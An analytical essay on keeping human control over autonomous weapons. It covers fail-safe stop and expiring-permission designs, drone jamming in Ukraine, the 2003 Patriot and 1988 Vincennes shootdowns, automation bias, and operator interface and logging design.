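Most weapons with a stop command keep attacking until somebody sends it. A weapon can instead be designed to stop unless an operator keeps renewing its permission to attack, much as some trains brake unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal. The operator sends a coded message every minute or so, and the weapon ends its attack if the messages stop.

Missile ranges already use systems that stop a vehicle without a command. With the "loss-of-command-link fail-safe" in the Range Commanders Council standard, a receiver on the vehicle monitors a tone or message from the ground. If the signal is missing for longer than a set period, the system terminates the flight. Engineers choose the period to suit the vehicle's performance, since a fast missile can do more damage in the same time.

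The standard explicitly allows for some flights ending without good reason. The vehicle's owner must estimate how likely this is and accept the loss. Engineers can make it rarer by connecting two receivers so that neither ends the flight for lack of a signal until both have lost it. This connection must not block a termination that someone has ordered. A weapon could use the same design to reduce accidental stops without making deliberate ones harder.

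Tolerating more missed messages makes a munition less likely to abort by accident, but slower to stop when the operator withdraws permission. Suppose a munition flies for 40 minutes, needs its permission renewed every minute and misses 5% of the messages at random. If one missed message ends the attack, it has only a 13% chance of completing the flight (0.95⁴⁰). If it takes three misses in a row, the chance rises above 99%, but the munition may go on attacking for up to three minutes after the operator decides to stop renewing. That is far too slow to stop a dive that lasts 9 seconds. Expiring permission is therefore best combined with an ordinary stop command over the same link.

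The great advantage of a weapon that stops when it no longer receives permission is that it stops even if nobody can send a stop command, for example because the operator has died. But the design has serious military drawbacks. An enemy can interrupt permission with enough radio noise, which is easier than defeating the encryption to fake a stop command. Sending a message every minute also gives the enemy repeated chances to locate the transmitter. And forces could not use such a weapon beyond the reach of any link, for example deep under water.

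A weapon that continues unless told to stop avoids most of these losses, but its operator can't stop it while it is jammed. If friendly troops advance into the search area ahead of schedule during that time, the munition may attack them.

Permission can last longer than a minute and can be given without a radio. The crew of a ship's gun can renew it by pressing a button, and a munition over empty desert might need renewal only once an hour. The time and area limits in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) already work somewhat like this, since they in effect make the launch order a permission that expires.

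### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has pushed manufacturers the other way, toward drones that continue an attack after losing contact. Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025 that signal jammers had become ubiquitous at the front and that countless drones on both sides had crashed before reaching their targets. To get around jamming, manufacturers use terminal guidance, in which the pilot chooses a target on the video feed, the software locks onto its image, and the drone keeps flying toward it even if it loses contact. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a case of this, shown in video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone.

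Trench Art, a publication that covers the drone war, dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on small quadcopters and 2026 on larger fixed-wing drones. Companies now sell the guidance as an add-on. UNITED24 Media's *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* mentions a module called the TFL-1 and "strike kits" for small drones.

With terminal guidance, the last moment an operator can stop a drone is when the link fails rather than shortly before impact, and enemy jamming largely determines when that happens. A drone flying at 100 km per hour that loses contact 2 km from its target continues for another 72 seconds with nobody able to call it off. Jamming may also endanger the people it is meant to protect, because a Russian unit that jams the drone attacking its truck also prevents the Ukrainian pilot from aborting if an ambulance pulls up alongside.

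The pilot's choice of target may also be inexact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that the software had been trained on cars, motorcycles and other vehicles. He said that if he marked a point two or three kilometers from a car during the approach, the system would adjust to the car. Ukraine maintains that a human must make any decision to strike. That rule covers only the start of an attack, so a drone can comply with it even if no one can stop the drone afterward.

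Some Russian drones have no link to an operator. The ordinary Molniya is a plywood attack drone with a declared range of up to 40 km and a radio link to its operator. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), a new version carries only a camera and an onboard computer, which handle navigation, the search for a target and the final attack. It has no control antenna, so Ukrainian jammers have no link to cut and its Russian operators cannot stop it after launch.

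The number of such weapons in use is hard to establish. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defense source who said that Ukraine had used that many in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km and can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. But the figure doesn't show how often a person had already picked the target. A Russian security source also quoted there said that some Ukrainian drones, those sent against high-value targets, were still under active control.

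Jamming has also led both sides to look for better links. Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't affect and which keeps the operator connected unless it breaks. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* attributes much of the growth in Russian strikes on supply routes from January 2026 to Starlink terminals, which Russian developers were adding to drones at scale. Jamming therefore explains why armies no longer trust ordinary radio links, but it doesn't justify building a drone that can't receive a stop command.

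A drone that can complete its attack alone could carry a small receiver used only for a stop command. The receiver would transmit nothing, so it would not give away the drone's position. Jamming it would not help the enemy, because the drone would carry on with its attack, as it does now. The receiver would add a little weight and expense, and someone might forge the command. Jamming would often make it useless at the front, but it could work farther back, where there is less jamming and more civilians are likely to be present.

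### Whether limits can replace a stop command

Israel argued in the CCW expert group that people can exercise their judgment before launch. If so, tight limits might replace a stop command and work more reliably.

On a single flight, a munition that nobody can stop is sometimes safer than one that operators can stop, if its time limit is short enough. Suppose that something unforeseen that ought to stop the attack, such as a line of refugees on a road, appears in the search area once every ten hours on average. The chance of this during a two-hour search is about 18%. If the operators notice in time and get a stop command through on 80% of such occasions, the chance that such an event occurs and the attack continues anyway is 3.6%. A munition with no communications link and a ten-minute limit has only a 1.7% chance of encountering such an event.

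But a weapon that stops after ten minutes also searches for only a twelfth as long as one that runs for two hours. To search for two hours, the army has to launch twelve of them, which brings the combined chance of an unforeseen event back to 18%. A shorter time limit reduces the risk mainly by reducing the amount of searching, while a stop command reduces the risk in every hour of searching. Using twelve launches does let someone check the road before each one, which is a form of renewed permission given on the ground.

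People can also choose limits to avoid dangers they foresee, such as the hours when a road is busy, but not to avoid a ceasefire that nobody expects. Some American mines in the Gulf War had 15-day timers, and the ground fighting lasted about 100 hours. A mine dropped on the last day with that setting would have stayed live for two weeks after the fighting stopped, even if its timer worked perfectly.

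## Whether operators notice, decide and act in time

A stop command helps only if the person who can send it realizes in time that something is wrong. Much of the evidence on this comes from air defense, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen, although soldiers were at the controls both times.

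### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery needs an operator's consent to fire in its semi-automatic mode, but in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for over 35 years, urged caution about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper but did not persuade the Army.

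Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

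The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The jet's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

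The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had held fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The board's figure of one minute may count from a different moment, but it deserves more weight because the board studied this incident in detail and had American witness statements. Even a full minute was of little use to a crew trained to fire early and trust the system.

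After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from Baghdad. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US Navy, reports that an early-warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but the Patriot system did not match those tracks with its own and listed the jets as unknown. A Patriot battery then reported an incoming ballistic missile. A second battery also reported one and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

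The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor hit an F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Hawley's account, the supposed missile was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, and the interceptor's own seeker found the jet. The official summary says instead that the operators mistook the jet for a missile and that the command post ordered the launch.

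If Hawley is right, the standby rule had turned a veto into a form of consent, because nothing could fire until a person acted. The rule failed because the action that gave consent looked like routine preparation. A separate command to fire, which nobody could give by accident, would have been much safer.

Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

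### What the inquiries found and what changed

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of air routes. The longer list is more useful because transponders will keep failing, and the other seven factors determine what happens when they do.

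The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, criticized Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. US Patriots fired on two friendly jets, about one for every 20,500 sorties, but those jets made up 18% of the 11 targets they engaged. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms for each real one, so crews have good reason to doubt an alarm.

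After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists later improvements, including satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that better identifies aircraft and matches tracks from different sensors.

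The Army also tried out a larger command post that would take the decision to fire away from two people in a van. But Hawley reports that in the operational test of the new software and command post, crews still shot at friendly aircraft too often. By 2017 the Army was using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still left these jobs before they became really proficient.

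Poor preparation also contributed to the cruiser Gettysburg shooting down a Navy jet in 2024. Air Force Times reports that investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis air-defense system, but the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire. Aegis had collected accurate data on the aircraft, unlike the Patriot system in 2003.

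In a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes a ship in a gunfight with Iranian boats, turning so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over. The airliner took off from an airfield that fighters also used, headed toward the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat.

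A sailor querying the aircraft's transponder read a military code and announced that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because the equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically and the operator had to adjust the range by hand. The tactical information coordinator then reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three other people in the room also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. Rogers ordered the launch 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

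The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes the investigators' conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Crew members who expected an attack seem to have interpreted the data as evidence of one.

Crowe argued that none of the errors was critical. A fighter could have used a civilian code, for example, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He is right that Rogers would have faced a hard choice even with correct information, but judging the errors one at a time understates their effect, because two errors that each look minor can together change a decision. To use invented numbers, suppose an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that an aircraft is hostile, or odds of 1 to 4. If a false report of a military code triples those odds and a false report of a descent triples them again, they become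 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. Correcting either report alone would leave the chance at 43%.

Crowe also thought the ship's large screens might show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and that a senior officer should confirm reports of this when the captain is about to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests, and that it disciplined nobody.

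### Why operators trust the machine

A Patriot operator may watch a screen for days before anything happens. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that a long run without errors makes them check less. When something goes wrong, operators need time to work out what the system has been doing before they can intervene sensibly.

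Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most.

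If soldiers respond similarly, a brief introduction to a weapon could make a crew more likely to trust it too much than no introduction would. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of who is prone to automation bias than of how often a trained crew would make a fatal mistake.

Experienced operators have another reason to defer. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, predicts that people will hesitate more as the machines become more accurate, because anyone who disagrees with a system that is usually right will doubt their own judgment. The paper gives a counterexample, a Soviet officer whose computer warned of an incoming nuclear strike and rated the warning as highly reliable. He declined to report it, and the warning turned out to be false.

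Jensen and Sharp want armies to encourage people to intervene, but also to punish those who make things worse by intervening without justification. These aims conflict. An operator who lets the machine make a mistake can say they followed procedure, as the Patriot crews could. If an operator who wrongly stops it risks a court-martial, most operators will do nothing when in doubt.

### What driving studies add

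Psychologists have mostly used driving simulators to measure how quickly people take over from a machine. A car drives itself, an alarm sounds, and the experimenters time how long the driver takes to resume control. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People take longer when there is no emergency. In one such experiment, by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

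In the earlier example of a ship's gun facing a supersonic missile, the crew had just under 3 seconds to veto the shot. A crew that reacted as fast as the average driver would need almost all of that time to respond.

Pressing a stop button takes less skill than steering out of trouble, but in most other ways a weapon operator's task is harder than a driver's. The alarm tells the driver that something is wrong, whereas a weapon that has mistaken a bus for a truck gives no alarm. Drivers can also see the road for themselves, and braking is usually a safe first response, while an air-defense crew see only symbols and may be killed if they hold fire. Driving times are therefore best treated as a minimum for an operator who must also discover the problem and judge it, and they don't show how long it takes to notice an error without an alarm.

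### How many weapons one person can supervise

Armies hope to save on staff by giving one operator several weapons. Robotics researchers use a simple formula, known as fan-out, to estimate how many machines a person can handle:

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the operator) + 1

Suppose a loitering munition can search unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. The operator can attend to four others while it searches, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. If the operator also needs 15 seconds to remember what each munition was doing, each turn takes 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

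This is an upper limit, because it assumes that no two munitions need an operator's attention at the same time. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) asked people to redirect simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Performance held up with 8 or 12 missiles but dropped with 16. The missiles mostly flew themselves, and the participants' task was to assign them to targets.

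To stop a mistaken attack, the operator has to be looking at the right munition at the right time. An operator who checks five munitions in turn, for 15 seconds each, takes 75 seconds to complete a round. If one munition starts a 9-second dive at a random moment without an alarm, the operator has a 32% chance of looking at it at any point during the dive ((15 + 9) ÷ 75). In many of those cases they will look too late to stop the attack.

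An operator could handle five such munitions much more safely if each had to request approval before diving and kept circling until the operator responded. If two requests came at once, one munition would have to circle for longer and use more fuel. If the munitions instead attacked unless the operator vetoed them, one of the two attacks would probably go ahead unexamined.

### Sharkey's levels of control

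Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, divides human control into five levels. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt these levels and propose a rule for each.

| Level | Who does what | If the operator does nothing | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | No attack | Allowed by default |
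| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | No attack | Allowed by default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack | Possible exception for known, mapped targets, or where there are no civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | The attack goes ahead | Possible exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
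| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | The attack goes ahead | Never allowed |

Sharkey's version of level 4 gives the person a limited time to veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini leave out the time limit, which makes the level sound safer than it may be. If the veto period lasts two seconds and the operator needs eight to notice a mistake, the operator can't veto it in time and the weapon in effect works at level 5. Hawley makes a similar point about skill, calling an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

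A short deadline is less dangerous when the operator must consent to an attack, but consent can become a formality. Sharkey worries about level 3, where the system recommends a single target, because people tend to approve the recommendation without looking for evidence against it. At level 2 the operator has to choose among several targets, which at least requires a reason for the choice. An operator who approves 200 recommendations in an hour has 18 seconds for each on average, which is hardly enough to make a decision about every target.

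### The operator as a fail-safe

Amoroso and Tamburrini, members of an academic group that campaigns for arms control on robots, say human control has three purposes. It should ensure that someone is accountable, keep decisions about life and death with moral agents, and act as a fail-safe that prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians. Of the three, the fail-safe depends most on whether operators can act in time.

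Amoroso and Tamburrini argue for a human fail-safe because machines and people fail differently. In tests, researchers trying to fool image-recognition software have produced bizarre mistakes that a person would easily notice and avoid. A person and a machine can therefore catch each other's errors, even if the machine makes fewer overall. This works only if the person has independent information. The Patriot crew mostly saw the machine's own conclusions, so they had little to check them against. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want operators to see the underlying data and the reasons for a recommendation.

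Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of control for all weapons. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise control by planning an attack. They accept this only up to a point for known targets, and it does not help when a weapon looks for targets of opportunity among civilians. Requiring close control of every weapon would be too strict, and might ban systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome that shoot down incoming missiles and shells.

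They propose strict control by default, at level 1 or 2, with exceptions that states agree on internationally for particular weapons and uses. The exceptions would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Before a strike on a mapped bunker, for instance, an operator might only have to confirm that nothing had changed. Loitering, learning and swarming would always count in favor of stricter control, because they make a weapon less predictable. Current use of the Harpy, which nobody supervises after launch, would be illegal.

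It is sensible to put the burden on those who want less control, because they know most about the weapon. But the proposal's exception for defensive weapons is a weakness. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that some of these weapons must respond faster than a human can, and suggest aids such as coloring objects on the display by how closely they resemble known projectiles. If the crew still cannot react in time, they are not a fail-safe, and the safety of a passing airliner depends on when and where the weapon is switched on. That is close to the Dutch position that Amoroso and Tamburrini call overly permissive, although a ship's crew can switch the gun off before it fires at something else.

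States would find it even harder to agree on exceptions. After twelve years of talks in Geneva, they have not accepted even a general duty to keep the ability to stop weapons.

### Control at the trigger

CNA disputes that having a person pull the trigger protects civilians well. The study that covers the F/A-18 shootdown also describes several mistaken attacks in Afghanistan in which people made every decision.

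In 2011, insurgents had attacked a group of soldiers in Kunar province every day for a week when the soldiers saw figures who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon. Their commander approved an attack. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four.

In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours, during which the vehicles moved away from American troops. Analysts told the crew that children were present. The crew had time to tell the ground force that was deciding whether to attack, but did not. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

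Crews of piloted aircraft still make such errors. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down a US Air Force F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026, and that the military attributed this to "incorrect targeting".

CNA concludes that armies should make more of the difficult judgments before the moment of firing. From 2009, NATO-led forces in Afghanistan did this by studying what civilians normally did in an area, so that troops would not mistake routine behavior for a threat, and by placing snipers in advance to reduce the need for bombs and artillery. Civilian casualties from their operations fell, and the missions did not appear to suffer. CNA wants the Geneva talks to focus on reducing mistaken attacks and to treat human control as spread across the whole targeting cycle.

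CNA argues convincingly that control at the trigger is not enough, but its case that such control matters little is weak, because a list of attacks that killed civilians leaves out the attacks that someone called off. Even the Uruzgan attack supports keeping a person at the trigger. The helicopter pilots saw people in the brightly colored clothes that Afghan women often wear, stopped firing and reported possible civilian casualties. They stopped too late to save many of the victims, but an autonomous weapon with the same orders and no way to recognize those clothes would have kept shooting.

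Better preparation and a last human check also catch different errors. Studying daily life in a village would help soldiers recognize girls cutting grass, but it cannot reveal that a particular family will drive past at the moment of an attack.

### When intervention makes things worse

In a large missile attack, the people a weapon protects can die if an operator must approve each shot. Suppose 12 missiles arrive within 30 seconds and each approval takes 5 seconds. The operator can approve only six shots, so the other six missiles get through. Hawley calls this being "too closely on-the-loop" and supports near-autonomous operation against such attacks. Distrusting a system can also lead operators to misuse it as badly as trusting it blindly.

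A veto suits this situation better because the operator needs to act only on the exceptions. But with six or more targets on the screen at once, the operator is unlikely to pick out the one that is really a jet. A crew under missile attack has to trade a fast defense against a careful check of each target, and no display or training will fully remove that tradeoff.

This doesn't justify leaving the system in automatic mode between attacks. In 2003 the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, and the crew that shot down the Tornado was not under attack. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, partly because it expected missiles and aircraft to be more mixed in future wars than they had been in the Iraq war.

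It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would make a friendly jet less likely to appear where a crew expects a missile. The Tornado had followed its published procedure for returning to base. The UK Ministry of Defence report says the jet might have taken a different route if the procedure had been written with the Patriots' locations and range in mind.

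## Showing operators what they are responsible for

According to Hawley, the tactical director whose order led to Lieutenant White's death in 2003 thought the order would only make the launchers ready. A display at the command post reading "launchers will fire when ready" might have prevented the launch.

The word "responsible" covers both the task an operator has and the blame they may get if it goes wrong. A display should show the task clearly while the operator still has time to do it. A log helps others judge afterwards whether the operator did the task and whether anyone in the same position could have done it.

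Ioana Puscas studied these displays in 2022 for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. She describes the human–machine interface as the physical link through which operators monitor an autonomous weapon and, if necessary, deactivate or override it. She counts it as one of three means of control, along with limits on the weapon's settings and limits on where forces use it. Operators usually learn the weapon's search area from the interface, though the interface can't correct a badly chosen one.

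### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. They adapted the conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants a radar destroyed, but not if an ambulance is parked beside it. A munition that attacks whether or not the ambulance is there tracks the commander's reason for destroying the radar but not the reason for sparing it.

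Under the *tracing* condition, it must be possible to follow what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what may result, and that others can justly hold them answerable for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to be directly involved in firing the weapon. An operator who has a stop button but can't tell a bus from a truck on the screen contributes very little to tracking, while an engineer who trained the software to recognize buses may contribute a lot.

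The tracing condition is hard to meet because the same person has to understand how the system performs and expect to answer for what it does. Suppose an engineer knows how often the software mistakes a bus for a truck but doesn't expect to answer for any particular strike, while the commander expects to answer for the strike but has never seen the error rate. Tracing then fails, even if everyone's name is on file. A good interface can help by showing the commander the engineer's figures before the decision. It does less for tracking, except that a stop button lets an operator act on a reason the software can't detect.

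### Before activation

Before activating a weapon, the operator should be able to see which decisions the weapon will make alone, within what limits, and who approved those limits. The most useful information on the screen is probably what will happen if the operator does nothing. This shows whether the weapon needs consent to fire or will fire unless vetoed, so the operator doesn't have to remember what "semi-automatic" means on that model.

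A named authorization lists each limit with the name of the person who set it. It names the commander who set the area, the hours and the type of target, and the official who accepted the recognition software after testing, along with the test conditions. The operator's remaining responsibility is to check that the situation still matches what these people expected.

An authorization should also lapse when the settings change. Software can compute a short code from the complete settings, and the commander signs that code electronically. If someone widens the search area by a kilometer, the new settings produce a different code, and the weapon will not activate until the commander signs again. This would address Belgium's concern at the CCW talks that "a human" who authorizes a change could be an employee of the manufacturer.

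Designers can also make the operator type a reason before continuing. Hospitals' long experience with similar interruptions is discouraging. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug-safety alerts. A crew who must justify every activation will soon be typing a stock phrase such as "as planned". The prompt is more useful if it appears only when someone departs from the plan, for instance by extending the flight or activating the weapon despite a warning.

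Another kind of prompt makes people think before they see the machine's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such prompts reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. An army that chooses screens by asking its crews which they prefer may therefore choose one that helps them less.

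### During use

One of the best-known failures of a status display happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators thought the unlit light meant the valve had closed, and for more than two hours they misunderstood what was happening to the reactor.

An operator who presses a weapon's stop button may wrongly assume that the weapon has stopped its attack. The screen should show separately whether the operator has sent the stop command, whether the weapon has received it, and whether the weapon has actually turned away.

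The sketch below shows a screen for an invented mission. A loitering munition is searching at night for one type of air-defense radar near a road, and will attack unless someone stops it. Sergeant Reyes sees the screen at 02:31:12.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| If you do nothing | Munition 7 attacks target 2. Dive begins in 14 seconds |
| Stop | Possible. Press within 17 seconds |
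| Mode | Attacks unless stopped, since 02:14 |
| Target | Signal matches radar type R-3. No person has confirmed it |
| Changed since approval | Vehicle 60 meters from target, first detected 02:30:40, type unknown |
| Link and picture | Link working. Picture 1 second old |
| Limits | Inside search area. Search ends 02:50. One attack left |
| Sgt Reyes | Watches the video. Stops the attack if the target is wrong or civilians are near |
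| Maj Brandt | Set the area, hours and radar type. Only Maj Brandt can change them |

The dive starts in 14 seconds and lasts 9. Nothing useful can change in the last 3 seconds, and a command takes 3 seconds to reach the munition and have an effect, so Reyes has 14 + 9 − 3 − 3 = 17 seconds to think. Showing the 23 seconds to impact instead would lead Reyes to believe there were six more seconds than there are. If the link is slow or unreliable, the countdown has to use the longest likely delay.

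The target line keeps the software's classification from looking like an established fact. The missile symbol looked like one to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Nobody can read nine lines and study the video in 17 seconds, so the top two lines have to be large. The other seven are meant to be read in the quiet minutes before. An operator with five munitions would need a much sparser screen, which is one more reason to doubt that one person can be responsible for five attacks.

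Long missions also need a procedure for handing over control between operators. Pilots do this aloud. The first pilot says they are giving up the controls, the second says they have them, and the first confirms. A weapon's interface can copy this by keeping the outgoing operator in charge until the incoming one accepts, so that there is never a time when each thinks the other is watching. The incoming operator should also get a short note on what has changed and what is still in doubt. The handover record should include both operators' names and the exact time of acceptance.

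### The record afterwards

Suppose Reyes stops the attack. The log might then hold this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | 0417: stop command, munition 7 |
| Settings | Authorization 112, signed by Maj Brandt at 01:42. Software 3.2, radar library 19 |
| Operator | Sgt Reyes, accepted watch from Cpl Lind at 02:15:08 |
| Basis for attack | Match with R-3 scored 0.87. Attack threshold 0.80 |
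| Shown to operator | Saved screen 0417-A. Vehicle warning visible from 02:30:41 |
| Times | Stop pressed 02:31:24, received 02:31:26, munition turning 02:31:27 |
| Operator's reason | "Vehicle could be an ambulance." Added 02:36 |
| Code of entry 0416 | 9f3c…71 |
| Code of this entry | 41ab…e8 |

The munition turned away five seconds before the last moment it could be stopped, at 02:31:32. Reyes typed the reason five minutes later. Requiring a reason before accepting a stop command would be dangerous, so the prompt for one has to come afterwards.

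Investigators need the saved screen as much as the weapon's own data. If they have only the munition's sensor record, they may blame Reyes for missing something that the munition detected but never displayed. The log should also identify who chose the threshold of 0.80 and which test results they based it on.

The codes at the bottom make changes to the log detectable. The computer calculates each code from the whole entry, including the previous entry's code. If an officer later changes 02:31:24 to 02:31:20, the code for entry 0417 no longer matches the entry, and neither does the copy of that code in entry 0418. Someone who controls the entire log could still recalculate every later code or delete the last few entries, so the system has to send the latest code every few minutes to somebody outside the unit, such as an inspector's office. Even then, the codes establish only that nobody has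 altered the log since the computer wrote it, not that the entries were correct.

A text log recorded at 500 bytes a second takes up only about 1.2 megabytes for a 40-minute flight, although video takes far more. Preserving the log is harder, because a munition that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, so the control station must store whatever the munition sends back. A drone with no link, like the new version of the Russian Molniya, sends back nothing, which leaves investigators with the wreckage and the launch settings, if anyone kept them.

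### Explaining why the weapon chose a target

The score of 0.87 in the log is a poor explanation because it doesn't show what the software was responding to. Explanation methods are meant to show this, for instance by marking the parts of an image that most affected the result.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 people with some training in machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. Only three did after seeing which parts of the pictures it had used. A military tester could similarly discover that a model recognizes launchers by the mud around them, and reject it before the weapon is used.

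The evidence is less favorable to showing operators explanations during an attack. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A highlighted picture can look like proof to an operator with 17 seconds to decide. Explanations seem most useful to engineers before activation and investigators afterwards, who have time to test them. During an attack, a plain statement of what the software hasn't checked would probably help the operator more than an explanation.

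### The wording in Geneva

The CCW expert group has discussed this in much more general terms. One version of the rolling text required the effects of LAWS to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". A later version left the clause out. Human Rights Watch asked for it to be restored, arguing that these qualities are essential to meaningful human control over force.

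The December 2025 text of the CCW GGE on LAWS kept a looser requirement that the people responsible for using a LAWS should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects. It also said states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", instructions and training. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed these measures in March because they would help users understand how the systems function.

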